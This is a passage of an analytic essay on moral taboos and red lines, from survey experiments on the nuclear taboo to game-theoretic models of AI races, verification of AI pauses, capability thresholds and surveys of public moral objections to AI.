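We shouldn't conclude that these people were comparing costs and benefits. Someone who would rather lose 100,000 Iranians than 20,000 Americans is treating one American life as worth at least five Iranian ones. With 2 million deaths, the ratio is a hundred to one. Yet approval was almost the same for both death tolls, a result that Sagan, in a talk reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017), called statistically insignificant but politically very significant. Preferences did respond to the death toll, though. Preble (2017) notes in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* that the strike that killed 2 million was the only one of the three that people judged worse than the ground offensive. Some people must therefore have approved of a strike they wouldn't have chosen.

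It is also unclear whether they felt the choice was tragic. A large majority of those who favoured the nuclear strike said that the Iranian people bore some responsibility for it, because they had not overthrown their government. Belief in retribution and approval of the death penalty were both strongly related to support for the strike. Someone who thinks the victims deserve their fate has less to agonise over than Marshall did. So there seem to be two ways around the taboo in a war, which can easily work together. People canweigh the сacred lives on their own side against it, or they can stop seeing the enemy's lives as sacred.

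*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports newer experiments that varied the number of soldiers at risk. In them, 2,957 Americans read a similar story about Iran, in which a ground war would kill 100, 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000 Americans. Another version gave no figure and mentioned only political tension and public opposition at home. People who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of a strike as the projected losses rose. Even 100 deaths produced significant support for a strike on 2 million people, and support was lower when the story gave no figure. We should expect this if the threat to soldiers' lives is what makes people treat the forbidden act as an option.

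Another comparison in that study is harder to explain by weighing lives. Some participants considered a nuclear strike that would reduce American deaths from 8,000 to zero, and others considered one that would reduce them from 20,000 to 12,000. Both strikes would save 8,000 soldiers, but the first had more support. A government that wants to break a taboo may therefore win more support by promising that no soldier will die than by promising a large reduction in deaths.

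The survey respondents were all answering questions about an imaginary war, and Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such scenarios leave out real political stakes and context. In a real crisis, opposition politicians, allies and churches would presumably argue against a strike, but the respondents heard none of those arguments. Sagan and Valentino argue that real support could instead be higher, because no questionnaire can recreate the urgency and emotion of 1945. Both may be right, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

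### When another weapon will do

Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, found much stronger resistance to nuclear weapons. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults about a hypothetical conflict in which Japan faces both China and Russia. The US military is considering a strike on a factory that makes weapons for Chinese or Russian warships. Each person compared ten pairs of possible strikes, rating their approval of each strike and choosing the one they preferred in each pair.

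The researchers varied four features of every strike at random:

- **Target:** a Chinese or a Russian factory.
- **Weapon:** cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological or nuclear.
- **Chance of destroying the factory:** 65% or 95%.
- **Deaths:** "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people.

The features vary independently, so this design can separate dislike of a weapon from dislike of the deaths it causes. Given a choice between a nuclear strike with a 95% chance of success and a non-nuclear strike with a 65% chance, people chose the non-nuclear strike 76% of the time.

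Allison and colleagues conclude that casualties mattered most, ahead of weapon type. Among participants, 71.4% said the number of deaths was very important to them, and 57.6% said the same of the weapon. But the weapon seems to have affected approval at least as much. On a five-point scale, approval fell by 0.57 points when deaths rose from "some" to "a massive amount", and by 0.91 points when the weapon was nuclear instead of conventional.

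The answers also show some of the marks of a protected value. Raising the chance of success from 65% to 95% added 0.27 points of approval for a conventional strike but only about 0.15 for a nuclear one. Raising the deaths from "some" to "massive" lowered approval by 0.72 points for a conventional strike and 0.30 for a nuclear one. This recalls the people who thought it as bad to destroy a small forest as a large one. But there are more ordinary explanations. People may already assume that any nuclear strike kills a great many, as Allison and colleagues suggest, and approval of nuclear strikes started so low that it had little room to fall.

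Fear of retaliation doesn't seem to explain the aversion. About 87% of respondents expected a significant counterattack after a conventional strike and about 88% after a chemical one, yet they disliked the chemical strike far more. But the survey didn't ask how bad the counterattack would be, and a nuclear reply from Russia is much worse than a conventional one.

Americans in this survey disliked nuclear weapons even more than chemical ones. *The Lesser Evil?* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2023), which surveyed 2,350 Americans and Britons, found more resistance to chemical strikes than to nuclear ones. Allison and colleagues think the results may differ because people associate chemical weapons with "rogue" states, which their own scenario did not bring up. If so, which of the two taboos is stronger depends on what a questionnaire brings to mind.

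How can most Americans prefer a nuclear strike in one survey and reject it by three to one in another? Much of the answer probably lies in what they lost by refusing:

| Study | Alternative to the nuclear strike | Cost of refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press and colleagues | A conventional strike on an al Qaeda target | The target is more likely to survive | People preferred the nuclear strike when it was more effective |
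| Sagan and Valentino | A ground invasion | 20,000 American soldiers die | 56% preferred the nuclear strike that killed 100,000 |
| Allison and colleagues | Another type of strike on a factory | A 30-point lower chance of success | 76% preferred the other strike |

In the factory scenario, keeping the taboo means accepting a lower chance of destroying some industrial buildings, but no American soldiers have to be sacrificed. In Tetlock's terms that is close to a taboo trade-off, and most people refused it. In the Iran scenario, lives are at stake whether or not the taboo is kept, and most people accepted breaking it. So the surveys contradict each other less than they seem to. The scenario used by Press and colleagues falls in between, because the al Qaeda laboratory was working on a nuclear bomb and a failed strike might have led to American deaths later.

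The studies differ in other ways too, and no single experiment has varied all of them. China and Russia can retaliate with nuclear weapons, while Iran in the scenario can't. Allison and colleagues also point out that their participants saw several non-nuclear weapons, whereas earlier surveys often offered one alternative or none. They accept that people might care more about effectiveness if the stakes were much higher, for example after an attack on American territory.

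Adding a worse option can also push people towards breaking a taboo. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, participants first chose between the ground war and one nuclear strike. They then learned of a revised plan with two possible targets, and could choose the ground war, a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, or one that would kill 2 million. Some people who had been appalled by the smaller strike came to support it as the lesser evil, although the strike itself had not changed.

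Bartels (2008) found a related effect in general moral judgements. When people evaluated a harmful decision on its own, their approval depended on the moral rules they endorsed. When they saw both choices together, their approval depended partly on total harm, and it no longer mattered whether someone did the harm or merely allowed it. Briefings for ministers usually set out the options side by side, which should favour whoever wants to break a taboo. However, the participants in *Too brutal for war* also saw their options in pairs, and they still avoided nuclear weapons. Comparison seems to weaken a taboo mainly when the alternatives look worse than breaking it.

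### "Our soldiers will die if the enemy's machines are faster"

These findings show how to get round a red line, and the same method applies easily to autonomous weapons. For example, a general could tell ministers that "our soldiers will die if the enemy's machines are faster". The general would be setting soldiers' lives against human dignity, and implying that the soldiers will die unless the army removes the human who slows its own machines down.

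The general can then make the breach look small, for example by proposing that the machines fire without a human decision only on vehicles, or only in the last two seconds before an impact. The general can also show the ministers a more extreme plan, such as a swarm that hunts for people across a whole city, so that the preferred plan looks moderate. If the public blames the enemy's population for the war, fewer people will worry about who gets hit.

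Competition makes this argument stronger than it was for Marshall, because each side's actions can make the other side's argument true. If one army fields faster machines to protect its soldiers, the other side's soldiers are in more danger, and their generals can make the same argument with better evidence. Both sides can cross the line while still caring about dignity. A company that merely fears losing a contract has a weaker case, since it is setting money against a sacred value. Its case is stronger if it can argue that a hostile country will build the system first and that people will die as a result.

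Sometimes the argument will be correct. If a human really can't decide fast enough to stop an incoming missile, the choice between dignity and lives is real, and it is fair to call it tragic. But whether there is another way is a factual question, and Leahy's example suggests challenging the argument on that point. Jamming, armour, or a machine that tracks targets and waits for permission to fire might save most of the same soldiers. Someone willing to defend a less effective option would have to tell the ministers about these alternatives before they decide.

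## The case that limits should rest on consequences, interests and verification

Even a general who felt no horror at chemical weapons could have accepted Leahy's case against using gas, because there was little point in using it if a blockade could defeat Japan. Some people think every lasting limit has a similar reason behind it, either that crossing it isn't worthwhile or that a rival would find out in time to respond.

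That is a claim about causes. Critics of taboos often also make the moral claim that a limit which cannot change with the evidence will forbid good uses and fail to cover new dangers. Someone could accept either claim without the other, for example by thinking that taboos are effective but regrettable.

### A game with a moral cost

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, each decide whether to build a forbidden AI weapon. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them, with A's payoff first.

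| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint, which gives each a payoff of 3, to a race, which gives each 2. But whatever B does, A gains 1 by building, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 2 instead of 1 if B builds. B is in the same position, so both build. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

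Now suppose people find the weapon so abhorrent that we subtract a moral penalty, m, from the payoff of any country that builds it. Building otherwise raises a country's payoff by 1 whatever the other does, so if m is more than 1 for both countries, each does better by holding back. With m at 1.5, for example, building alone is worth 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, and joining a race is worth 0.5, less than the 1 from holding back while the other builds. Both countries therefore hold back without a treaty or inspectors.

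If only A feels the horror, A still holds back, but B builds and gets 4. A gets 1, whereas it would have gotten 2 if it had felt no horror. People fear this outcome when they say that a country with scruples will lose to one without them.

The horror may also depend on what B does. Once B has the weapon, people in A may decide that their own soldiers' lives are at stake and stop feeling that building it is shameful. If the moral penalty m is 1.5 when A builds alone but disappears when B has also built, building alone is worth 2.5 to A and joining a race is worth the full 2. A then does best by matching B. This is an assurance game with two stable outcomes, one where both restrain and one where both build.

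Which one they reach depends on trust. Let q be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will restrain. On average, restraint is worth 3q + (1 − q) to A, and building is worth (4 − m)q + 2(1 − q). Restraint is better when

q > 1/m

A must be more than 67% confident that B will hold back if m is 1.5, but only more than 25% confident if m is 4. A country that feels stronger horror can therefore restrain itself with less trust in its rival. But if it is certain that its rival is building, it will build too, however large m is.

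A needs grounds for confidence in B but cannot observe B's moral beliefs. B's generals may say that the weapon disgusts them, but they would also say so if they were secretly building it. A can learn more by counting data centres or visiting factories, which is why people who hold the third position emphasise verification.

### When fear replaces horror

Fear that the technology will act against its builder would lower the payoff from building just as a moral objection would, so the payoffs in the table may be wrong for some kinds of AI.

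*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a true prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down for safety loses security if its rival continues, so both cut safety work to the minimum. But the formula includes only relative capability, so the risk of a disaster that would ruin both countries does not affect what either chooses.

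Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could start a war, produce a system nobody can control, or give a few people at home enough power to end democracy. They include these risks in the payoffs and conclude that each country would prefer not to build superintelligence if it trusted the other not to, which makes the situation an assurance game.

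How high does the risk have to be? *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple answer. Let W be the value of winning the race, D the harm of a catastrophe, and p the chance that the winner loses control. If neither side builds, each gets 0. Building alone is then worse than mutual restraint when

p > W / (W + D)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a risk above 10% is enough to turn the race into an assurance game. If catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, the risk must exceed 50%. A leader who expects victory to bring a golden age may therefore keep racing at a risk that would stop a leader who expects less from winning.

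Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and ask how bad the catastrophe must be for countries to pause. They calculate the answer for a winner-takes-all race between evenly matched rivals, with little doubt that superintelligence is possible. If catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both countries race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each pauses if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If one rival is ahead, there can also be a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, much like the game in which only A feels the horror.

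These models support the idea that self-interest can sustain a limit on superintelligence. They give less support for a limit on autonomous weapons, because a drone that picks its own targets doesn't threaten to destroy the country that owns it. The main risk falls on other people, so the country would accept a limit only if it cared about them or feared how a rival would respond.

A limit that rests on fear also lasts only as long as the fear does. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) conclude that countries are more likely to speed up development when the benefits of being first exceed the risks they perceive. A reassuring safety test could therefore restart a race, even if the reassurance was unjustified.

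### What inspection can do

If A builds in secret in the original game, which has no moral cost, B has a chance d of discovering this in time to build as well, in which case both get 2. Secret building is worth 4 − 2d to A on average, while restraint is worth 3, so A has no reason to cheat if d is at least 50%. A moral cost of 0.5 is too small to stop A by itself, but it lowers the chance of discovery needed to deter A to 25%. Even a weak taboo can therefore be useful alongside inspection.

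*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses a 36-month pause in AI development between a leading country and a rival six months behind. In this example, a 32% chance of discovery in time is enough to leave a cheater worse off on average. About two in three secret programmes would still succeed, so this much inspection might deter a government that weighs the odds but would give poor protection against one willing to gamble.

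Inspection also costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains from the pause. Under Gan's agreement, both countries keep adding computer chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. The follower would need 12 months to draw level with the leader at the start, but less than six after two years. Inspectors therefore have to find cheating sooner as the pause goes on, and after 18.9 months the necessary inspection costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of inspection would let the agreement last until month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting.

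Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a date to plan around. But the result shows that a limit resting on interests can expire even if nobody changes their mind about the danger. This matters for proposals such as the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan discusses.

An absolute taboo can make such an agreement weaker. Inspection deters cheating only if the other country will restart its own programme when it finds out. In Gan's example, restarting is worth 1.0 to the country that kept its word, and continuing to wait is worth 0.6. If its people's moral abhorrence of the work lowers the value of restarting by more than 0.4, it will keep waiting, and inspection won't deter a rival that knows this. A taboo that lapses once the rival has built the banned system would leave the threat to restart intact.

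Governments also dislike inspection because it gives away secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Autonomous weapons seem to be a hard case. A drone that waits for permission to fire can look identical to one that doesn't, so an inspector might have to examine its software and could learn how to defeat the drone.

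Katzke and Futerman are pessimistic about controlling AI in general for a similar reason: its military and civilian uses look alike, and it will spread throughout the economy. They are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence, because developing it would probably take enormous data centres that other countries could easily observe. They acknowledge this would change if developers learned to split the work among many sites or do it with far less computing power.

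Detecting a violation achieves little if nobody acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that the US government is usually reluctant to challenge violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. The institute also doubts that hostile states will ever limit capabilities they consider critical. Treaties with inspection do fail. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces, Open Skies and Conventional Forces in Europe treaties as abandoned, and Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process in 2023.

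A defender of the third position can reply that those treaties failed because the parties' interests had changed. That may be true, but it explains nothing if we infer the interests from the outcome. We would have to show that the interests had changed before looking at whether anyone crossed the limit. Taboos can also shape interests. A government that keeps to a limit because its allies would be appalled is acting in its own interest, but the allies may be appalled because of a taboo.

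### Answering to evidence

A taboo could be a mistake even if everyone obeyed it. The psychologists Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht have raised this worry about moral opposition to AI. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, in their research, most American opponents of AI said they would keep their view even if AI proved safe and beneficial.

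Inzlicht thinks people should moralise as little as possible and that, when they do, their moral views should respond to evidence about harms and benefits. Someone with an absolute conviction has no way to discover that it is mistaken. For example, many people have believed that homosexuality is an abomination. If they believe this regardless of consequences, evidence that it is harmless cannot change their minds. Inzlicht does accept that morality needs some absolute rules.

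In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) grants that an absolute objection to AI could be reasonable but questions whether it is. She doesn't want critics to lose interest. AI companies have money and lobbyists while their critics have little power, and companies can easily ignore critics who get the facts wrong.

The economist Robin Hanson (2023), in *We See The Sacred From Afar, To See It The Same*, offers a theory that would explain why groups decide badly about the things they value most. People tend to think about nearby things in detail and distant things in simple, abstract terms. Hanson suggests that groups treat sacred things as distant even when they are close. A sick person sees the details of a treatment while a healthy friend sees only medicine in general, so they may disagree about the treatment. If both look from a distance, they see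 the same thing and the shared view binds them together, but neither examines the treatment closely.

Hanson's main example is medicine. On the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that the United States spends 18% of its national income on medicine and argues that the last part of that spending brings almost no extra health. According to Hanson's theory, people don't check whether it does because checking would mean putting a price on lives. The theory is a conjecture that fits many of the ways people treat sacred things, but no experiment has shown that treating a limit on AI as sacred leads to worse decisions about it.

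If machines turn out to be better than soldiers at hitting only legitimate targets, a rule that no machine may decide alone to kill a person will forbid the safer option. The same rule would permit a system that sends an officer a hundred targets an hour, as long as the officer spends a few seconds approving each one. People who treat the rule as sacred may accept this because a human has technically decided.

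### Measure, then require safeguards

Capability thresholds, which tie safeguards or a halt to a measured level of ability, are meant to avoid this problem. A regulator or developer names a danger, such as an AI system that could help an amateur make a deadly pathogen, and chooses the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious. Testers then compare each new system with that level, and nobody has to find the ability abhorrent for the limit to apply. The regulator can add a threshold when tests reveal a new danger and let work continue when safeguards improve.

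Scientists applied the same logic to the first atomic bomb. Some feared that it would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Taken literally, his position would have ruled out the test however small the risk. But *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that scientists calculated before the test that the probability was small, and they went ahead.

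A threshold can also apply to risk. Gan describes a scheme from the AI Futures Project in which outside assessors estimate the chance that each company's work will cause a catastrophe, and the government caps that chance. In the project's worked example, this cuts the overall chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, though both figures are based on judgement.

Competition is a problem for thresholds as well as taboos. When Gan adds a foreign rival that keeps racing, a monthly ceiling on risk makes the leading country's programme safer but raises the risk to the world. The ceiling slows the leader most when its AI is already very capable, which is when the rival can catch up.

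### Replies from defenders of absolute limits

People who stand to profit from crossing a line can skew the estimates. Suppose the expected harm of a weapon is five times its benefit. An enthusiastic official doubles the estimated benefit, halves the probability of an accident and halves the damage an accident would do. Each change might be defensible, but together they shift the comparison by a factor of eight, and the weapon now appears worth building. A company can likewise give its testers less time or easier systems to test, and it can move any threshold it set for itself.

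An official has no numbers to adjust under a taboo, but can achieve much the same result by redescribing the choice as tragic. Calculation also has an advantage, because a critic can find the doubled benefit and demand a correction. The critic needs access to the figures and some independence from the people who produced them, which secret weapons programmes rarely allow.

Rule consequentialists share the critics' concern with results but defend unbending rules. They think we should judge rules by their results and follow the best ones, even when breaking one seems better. Suppose leaders are tempted to cross a line on 100 occasions. On five of them crossing would do good worth 10 units, and on the other 95 it would do harm worth 100. Leaders who judge case by case recognise all five good opportunities but mistake 2% of the bad ones for good. On average they gain 50 units and lose 190, so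 they do worse than leaders who never cross the line, who gain and lose nothing. Case-by-case judgement does better only if leaders misjudge fewer than about one in 190 of the bad cases, which would be hard to achieve in a war.

This is a good argument for a strict rule, but it depends on the numbers. If each bad crossing did only 5 units of harm, the leaders who judge for themselves would lose less than 10 units and still gain 50. So a rule consequentialist needs evidence to choose the rule, and has reason to reconsider it if the technology changes.

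Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results. An abolitionist who learned that slavery made everyone else richer would have had no reason to reconsider, and few people today would call that closed-minded. Deontologists still need evidence, because an objection that ignores consequences can depend on other facts, such as whether an officer really chose a target or just pressed a button.

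This answers part of Inzlicht's worry, but the example of homosexuality remains difficult because people who condemned it also thought they had identified an act that was wrong in itself. A deontologist can say that they were mistaken about what people owe each other and that the abolitionist was not. But if deontologists can't use consequences to determine which absolute convictions are mistaken, they need another method, and they disagree about what it is.

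### Calculation chooses the line, taboo guards it

A mixed view tries to keep the advantages of both moral taboos and cost-benefit reasoning. Governments and experts would first compare the consequences of different limits and choose one that is simple enough to defend. Staff colleges, professional codes and public opinion would then make a breach shameful, so that officials under pressure wouldn't reopen the question. Reviews would be rare and held on fixed dates, well away from a crisis, so the limit would have fewer occasions to fail.

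Anthropic has tried something like this with its AI model, Claude. In the constitution it wrote for Claude, quoted by the Prindle Institute, Anthropic says it generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. It still lists some things that Claude should never do, and tries to explain why, in the hope that Claude will agree.

Hanson's theory suggests that people would struggle to hold something sacred if they knew that someone had chosen it for its usefulness. According to *Sacred values of future AIs*, which summarises the theory, a sacred value binds a group only if its members don't believe that binding the group is its purpose. If a ministry announced that citizens should feel horror at autonomous weapons because horror improves compliance, the citizens would probably feel manipulated instead.

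Medical confidentiality suggests that people can justify a rule by its usefulness and still feel morally bound by it. Doctors can explain that patients speak more frankly when they trust their doctor, and most would still be ashamed to gossip about a patient. But this rule is useful because it protects patients, whom doctors care about anyway. People may find it harder to revere a limit whose main merit is that two enemies could both recognise it. A taboo would then be better at sustaining a ban on machines that kill people than a cap on computing power, even if the cap prevented more harm.

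The public might also forget, over a generation or two, that anyone calculated where to put the line, but limits on AI may be tested sooner than that. The officials who chose the line could still be in office when a general asks to cross it, and they would remember which benefits they had weighed and how close the decision had been. *Sacred values of future AIs* offers a discouraging comparison with the clergy, who have more religious doubts than ordinary believers because they see how things work behind the scenes.

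## Whether public objections to AI are insensitive to consequences

A taboo can protect a limit only if enough people would be appalled to see it crossed, and surveys on civilian AI give some idea of how many already feel that way. If a large share of the public would refuse certain uses of AI however well they worked, those objections could support a taboo. If most objections would fade as the technology improved, a limit would have to rely on interests or inspection, at least until people came to feel differently.

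### A majority of a minority

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Oldemburgo de Mello, Inzlicht and four colleagues, found that most American opponents of AI would keep their view whatever AI's benefits. After several revisions, the preprint now contains four studies, up from two in earlier versions.

The first study looks for moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines moralised AI about as much as they moralised vaccines and genetically modified organisms, two technologies with a long history of moral opposition. The sharpest rise in moral language came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. But this is weak evidence that people would reject AI whatever its consequences. A headline that calls a hiring program unfair uses moral language about a harm, and its writer might drop the complaint if someone fixed the program.

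The surveys are more informative. They asked representative samples of Americans about several applications, including AI-generated art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Most opponents showed three signs of a moral objection: they said that good results would not change their minds, they thought a little of the practice was as wrong as a lot of it, and they thought it was wrong everywhere, whatever the local customs.

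However, few people were opponents in the first place. In the latest version, between 6% and 44% of participants opposed AI outright, depending on the application. The abstract says that "most" opponents were insensitive to consequences but doesn't give the share, so the table shows what two possible shares would mean for the whole population:

| | Oppose the use | Absolutists, if half of opponents are | Absolutists, if 80% of opponents are |
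|---|---|---|---|
| Least opposed application | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| Most opposed application | 44% | 22% | 35% |

Even if every opponent were an absolutist, absolutists would be a minority for every application. According to an earlier version of the preprint, most participants do not oppose using AI. Inzlicht likewise writes, in his introduction to an essay by Oldemburgo de Mello, that the people who moralise AI are a minority "despite how loud they are".

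A minority this size can still matter, since a few percent of voters can decide an election. But a taboo also deters a decision-maker through the people around her. The official in the earlier example found it worthwhile to study a forbidden weapon once only 40% of her colleagues obeyed the taboo. If her colleagues were like the public and only 22% of them felt strongly, shame would deter her even less.

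The versions of the preprint also differ on which objections are absolute. The second version says that most opponents of AI art, AI companionship and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits, which seems to leave chatbots as the exception among the four applications. If so, opponents of the most widely used application are the most open to evidence, which would make a taboo less likely to survive as the technology spreads. But the latest version describes most opponents as insensitive to consequences without singling out any application, so the apparent exception for chatbots is weak evidence.

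### One feeling about AI, or several?

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also tested whether people object to each application separately. They used structural equation modelling, a statistical technique that tests whether a few unobserved variables can account for the pattern in many answers. A single variable described the answers best. People who moralised AI art, for instance, also tended to moralise AI companions and legal tools. In their preprint, the researchers interpret this as a general moral feeling about AI rather than a separate estimate of risks and benefits for each use.

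A general distaste for AI is a weak basis for red lines. Schelling argued that a limit survives when people can easily tell which side of it an act is on, but this distaste applies both to a machine that launches missiles and to one that paints sunsets. Someone who feels it may support almost any restriction a campaign proposes, but won't insist on a particular one.

Still, people may distinguish between uses of AI even if their answers reflect a single factor. They may differ in their overall hostility to AI while agreeing about which uses are worst, and the gap between 6% and 44% suggests that they do. The factor also needn't be moral, because general distrust of technology companies or a habit of picking the strongest option on every scale would make the answers move together too.

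The fourth study gives some reason to take the survey answers seriously. The researchers invited participants back, 75 days after one survey and 573 days after another, to do a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People whose earlier moralisation score was one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less.

These attitudes predict what people do more than a year and a half later, even when acting on them means giving something up. That is more than most surveys on sacred values can show. But using AI 42% less is not refusing to use it. If the same proportion held further up the scale, someone two standard deviations above the average would still use it three or four times. A few people may have refused completely, which the average would not show. The study also can't rule out that people who moralise AI trust its answers less and avoided it partly because they expected it to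 grade badly.

### When AI does the job better

In their working paper *Performance or Principle* (2025), Friis and Riley tested sensitivity to consequences more directly. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Each person rated a sample of occupations twice, first for AI as it was and then for an imagined AI that could do the job better than a human at lower cost. The Harvard Business School AI Institute discusses the paper in *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

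The public supported automating 30% of the occupations in the first case and 58% in the second. So for more than a quarter of all occupations, better and cheaper AI was enough to win the public's support. Most apparent resistance to AI at work therefore seems to depend on how well it performs.

The remaining objections were harder to overcome. Friis and Riley developed a scale of moral repugnance, meaning the sense that using AI for something is inherently wrong whatever the benefits. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) reports strong repugnance toward using AI in about 12% of occupations, including funeral directors, athletes, artists, clergy, childcare workers and therapists. These jobs involve care, emotion or ritual, and in many of them a person's presence is part of what the customer wants. For example, few people would pay to watch a robot run 100 metres, even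 if it were faster than any athlete.

In the remaining occupations, roughly 30% of the total, people were unconvinced but not strongly repelled. These include bakers and nuclear reactor operators. Few people would consider reactor control sacred in the way that a funeral is. They may have doubted that the imagined AI would be as reliable as described in the survey.

These percentages count occupations, whereas those of Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues count people, so we can't compare them directly. An occupation can be on the supported side while a sizeable minority find its automation repugnant. The figures for single occupations are also rough, because each rests on few ratings. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the paper's abstract, gives a total of 23,570 ratings, or about 25 people per occupation. We can be fairly confident that a group of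 caring and spiritual jobs stands apart, but not that funeral directors belong in it and some neighbouring job doesn't.

A taboo on replacing people with AI gives little protection against automation that is introduced gradually and described as assistance. Support for AI that helps a human do the job was about 94% even with current AI. A company that wanted to automate therapy could therefore begin with a tool that drafts the therapist's notes, then add one that suggests what to say, and might never have to propose replacing the therapist. The Harvard Business School AI Institute advises businesses to keep some human involvement in sensitive work and to frame AI as assistance.

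Riley notes, however, that the survey didn't ask people about their own jobs, and he thinks they may be less comfortable with automation once it is happening. If he is right, some objections will grow stronger as AI improves.

### The reasons people give

If objections to AI were mostly absolute, the risks and benefits people see in a use would be poor predictors of whether they accept it. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* with 100 uses, from having a romantic relationship with a robot to letting AI decide criminal sentences. Each of the 589 American participants saw 12 uses. They marked whether each use was risky, created a benefit, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability, then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7.

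In the version published in 2026, Eriksson and colleagues report that these five qualities predict 91.4% of the variation in acceptability between uses, well above their target of 50%. Risk and benefit concern consequences, and it would be odd for them to matter if people ignored consequences. But a use can be dishonest or unnatural without hurting anyone. Since all five qualities contributed, the public seems to judge a use of AI partly by its consequences and partly by the kind of act it is.

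However, the 91.4% figure describes averages, which can hide people who object regardless of the benefits. Suppose 20% of people gave every use the lowest score, while everyone else scored strictly by perceived benefit. The average scores would be lower, but they would still follow perceived benefit perfectly. So this result doesn't contradict the finding that some people refuse regardless of the benefits.

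It is also possible that disapproval comes first, and that people who find a robot romance disgusting then rate it as risky because the survey asks about risk. Eriksson and colleagues tried to guard against this by averaging the ratings of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues give some reason to suspect it, since they found that people who moralise AI typically justify their opposition in practical terms. In the summary that Marginal Revolution quotes, Inzlicht writes that when someone offers three reasons against AI and each "dissolves" under scrutiny, that person is probably feeling rather than thinking.

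People who shift to a new reason for opposing AI when one objection is answered may still be responding to consequences. Someone who objects to AI because of its errors, its energy use and its effect on students can reasonably keep objecting after learning that it makes fewer errors, because the other two concerns remain. To tell whether people's opposition is insensitive to consequences, we would need to see whether they still object when all their practical concerns are answered at once.

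Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, came closer to this by asking people what would change their minds. Each of the 197 participants considered five possible uses of AI, which were either jobs, such as lawyer, primary school teacher and telemarketer, or personal health tools. They said whether the technology should be developed, explained why, and named a condition under which they would change their answer. The researchers used an AI model to sort the reasons into cost-benefit reasons, such as saving time, and rule-based reasons, such as the view that a human ought to do the task. They checked its work against 100 answers that people had classified.

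Rule-based reasons were more common when people rejected a use. Many of these rules concerned a need for humanness, either for empathy or because the interaction itself matters. This fits the occupations that Friis and Riley found to be off limits. But "it is wrong for a machine to teach small children" may be short for "small children will learn less from a machine", and the wording doesn't show which one a person means. The study also doesn't show how many people were absolutists, because everyone had to finish a sentence about when they would change their mind, and someone who would never change it had no natural way to complete the sentence.

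Experience seems to soften some objections and harden others. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were more accepting of it, though people who accept AI are also more likely to try it. But Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* reports that AI art becomes harder to accept once people understand how it is made. When Christie's sold a collection of AI works in early 2025, more than 6,000 artists protested that companies had trained the models on copyrighted images without consent.

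The artists' complaint shows that the usual test can miss what an objection depends on. Asked whether they would still object if AI art proved safe and beneficial, many of them would presumably say yes, and a researcher would record them as insensitive to consequences. But some of them might drop the objection if companies asked permission and paid. Their objection would then depend on how companies treat artists rather than on how much good the technology does, and a company could change its treatment of artists next year. An objection of this kind is much less useful than an unconditional one to anyone who wants a limit to last.

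### What "I would not change my mind" measures

An absolutist survey answer can reflect the conviction researchers are trying to measure, but it can also reflect simple dislike, as when someone who has had a bad meal says they will never eat at that restaurant again. Surveys give people few ways to express strong feeling, and ticking the most extreme answer has no consequences for them.

Respondents may also doubt the premise. Suppose a woman would accept an AI judge if she were 90% sure that it was fair. A survey asks her to imagine that it has proved fair, but she has heard such promises before and remains only 60% sure, so she answers that she would not change her mind. A man who thinks no machine should ever judge a human being gives the same answer. Ten years of honest court statistics might persuade her but not him, and that is the difference that matters for limits that have to last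 decades.

Another possibility is that people have not thought of a large enough benefit. When Baron and Leshner challenged people to think of one, absolute refusals fell by about three tenths. If opponents of AI changed their minds at the same rate, the 22% in the table above would fall to about 16%. That is only a guess, because nobody knows whether convictions about AI are as easy to change as convictions about dams and clothing.

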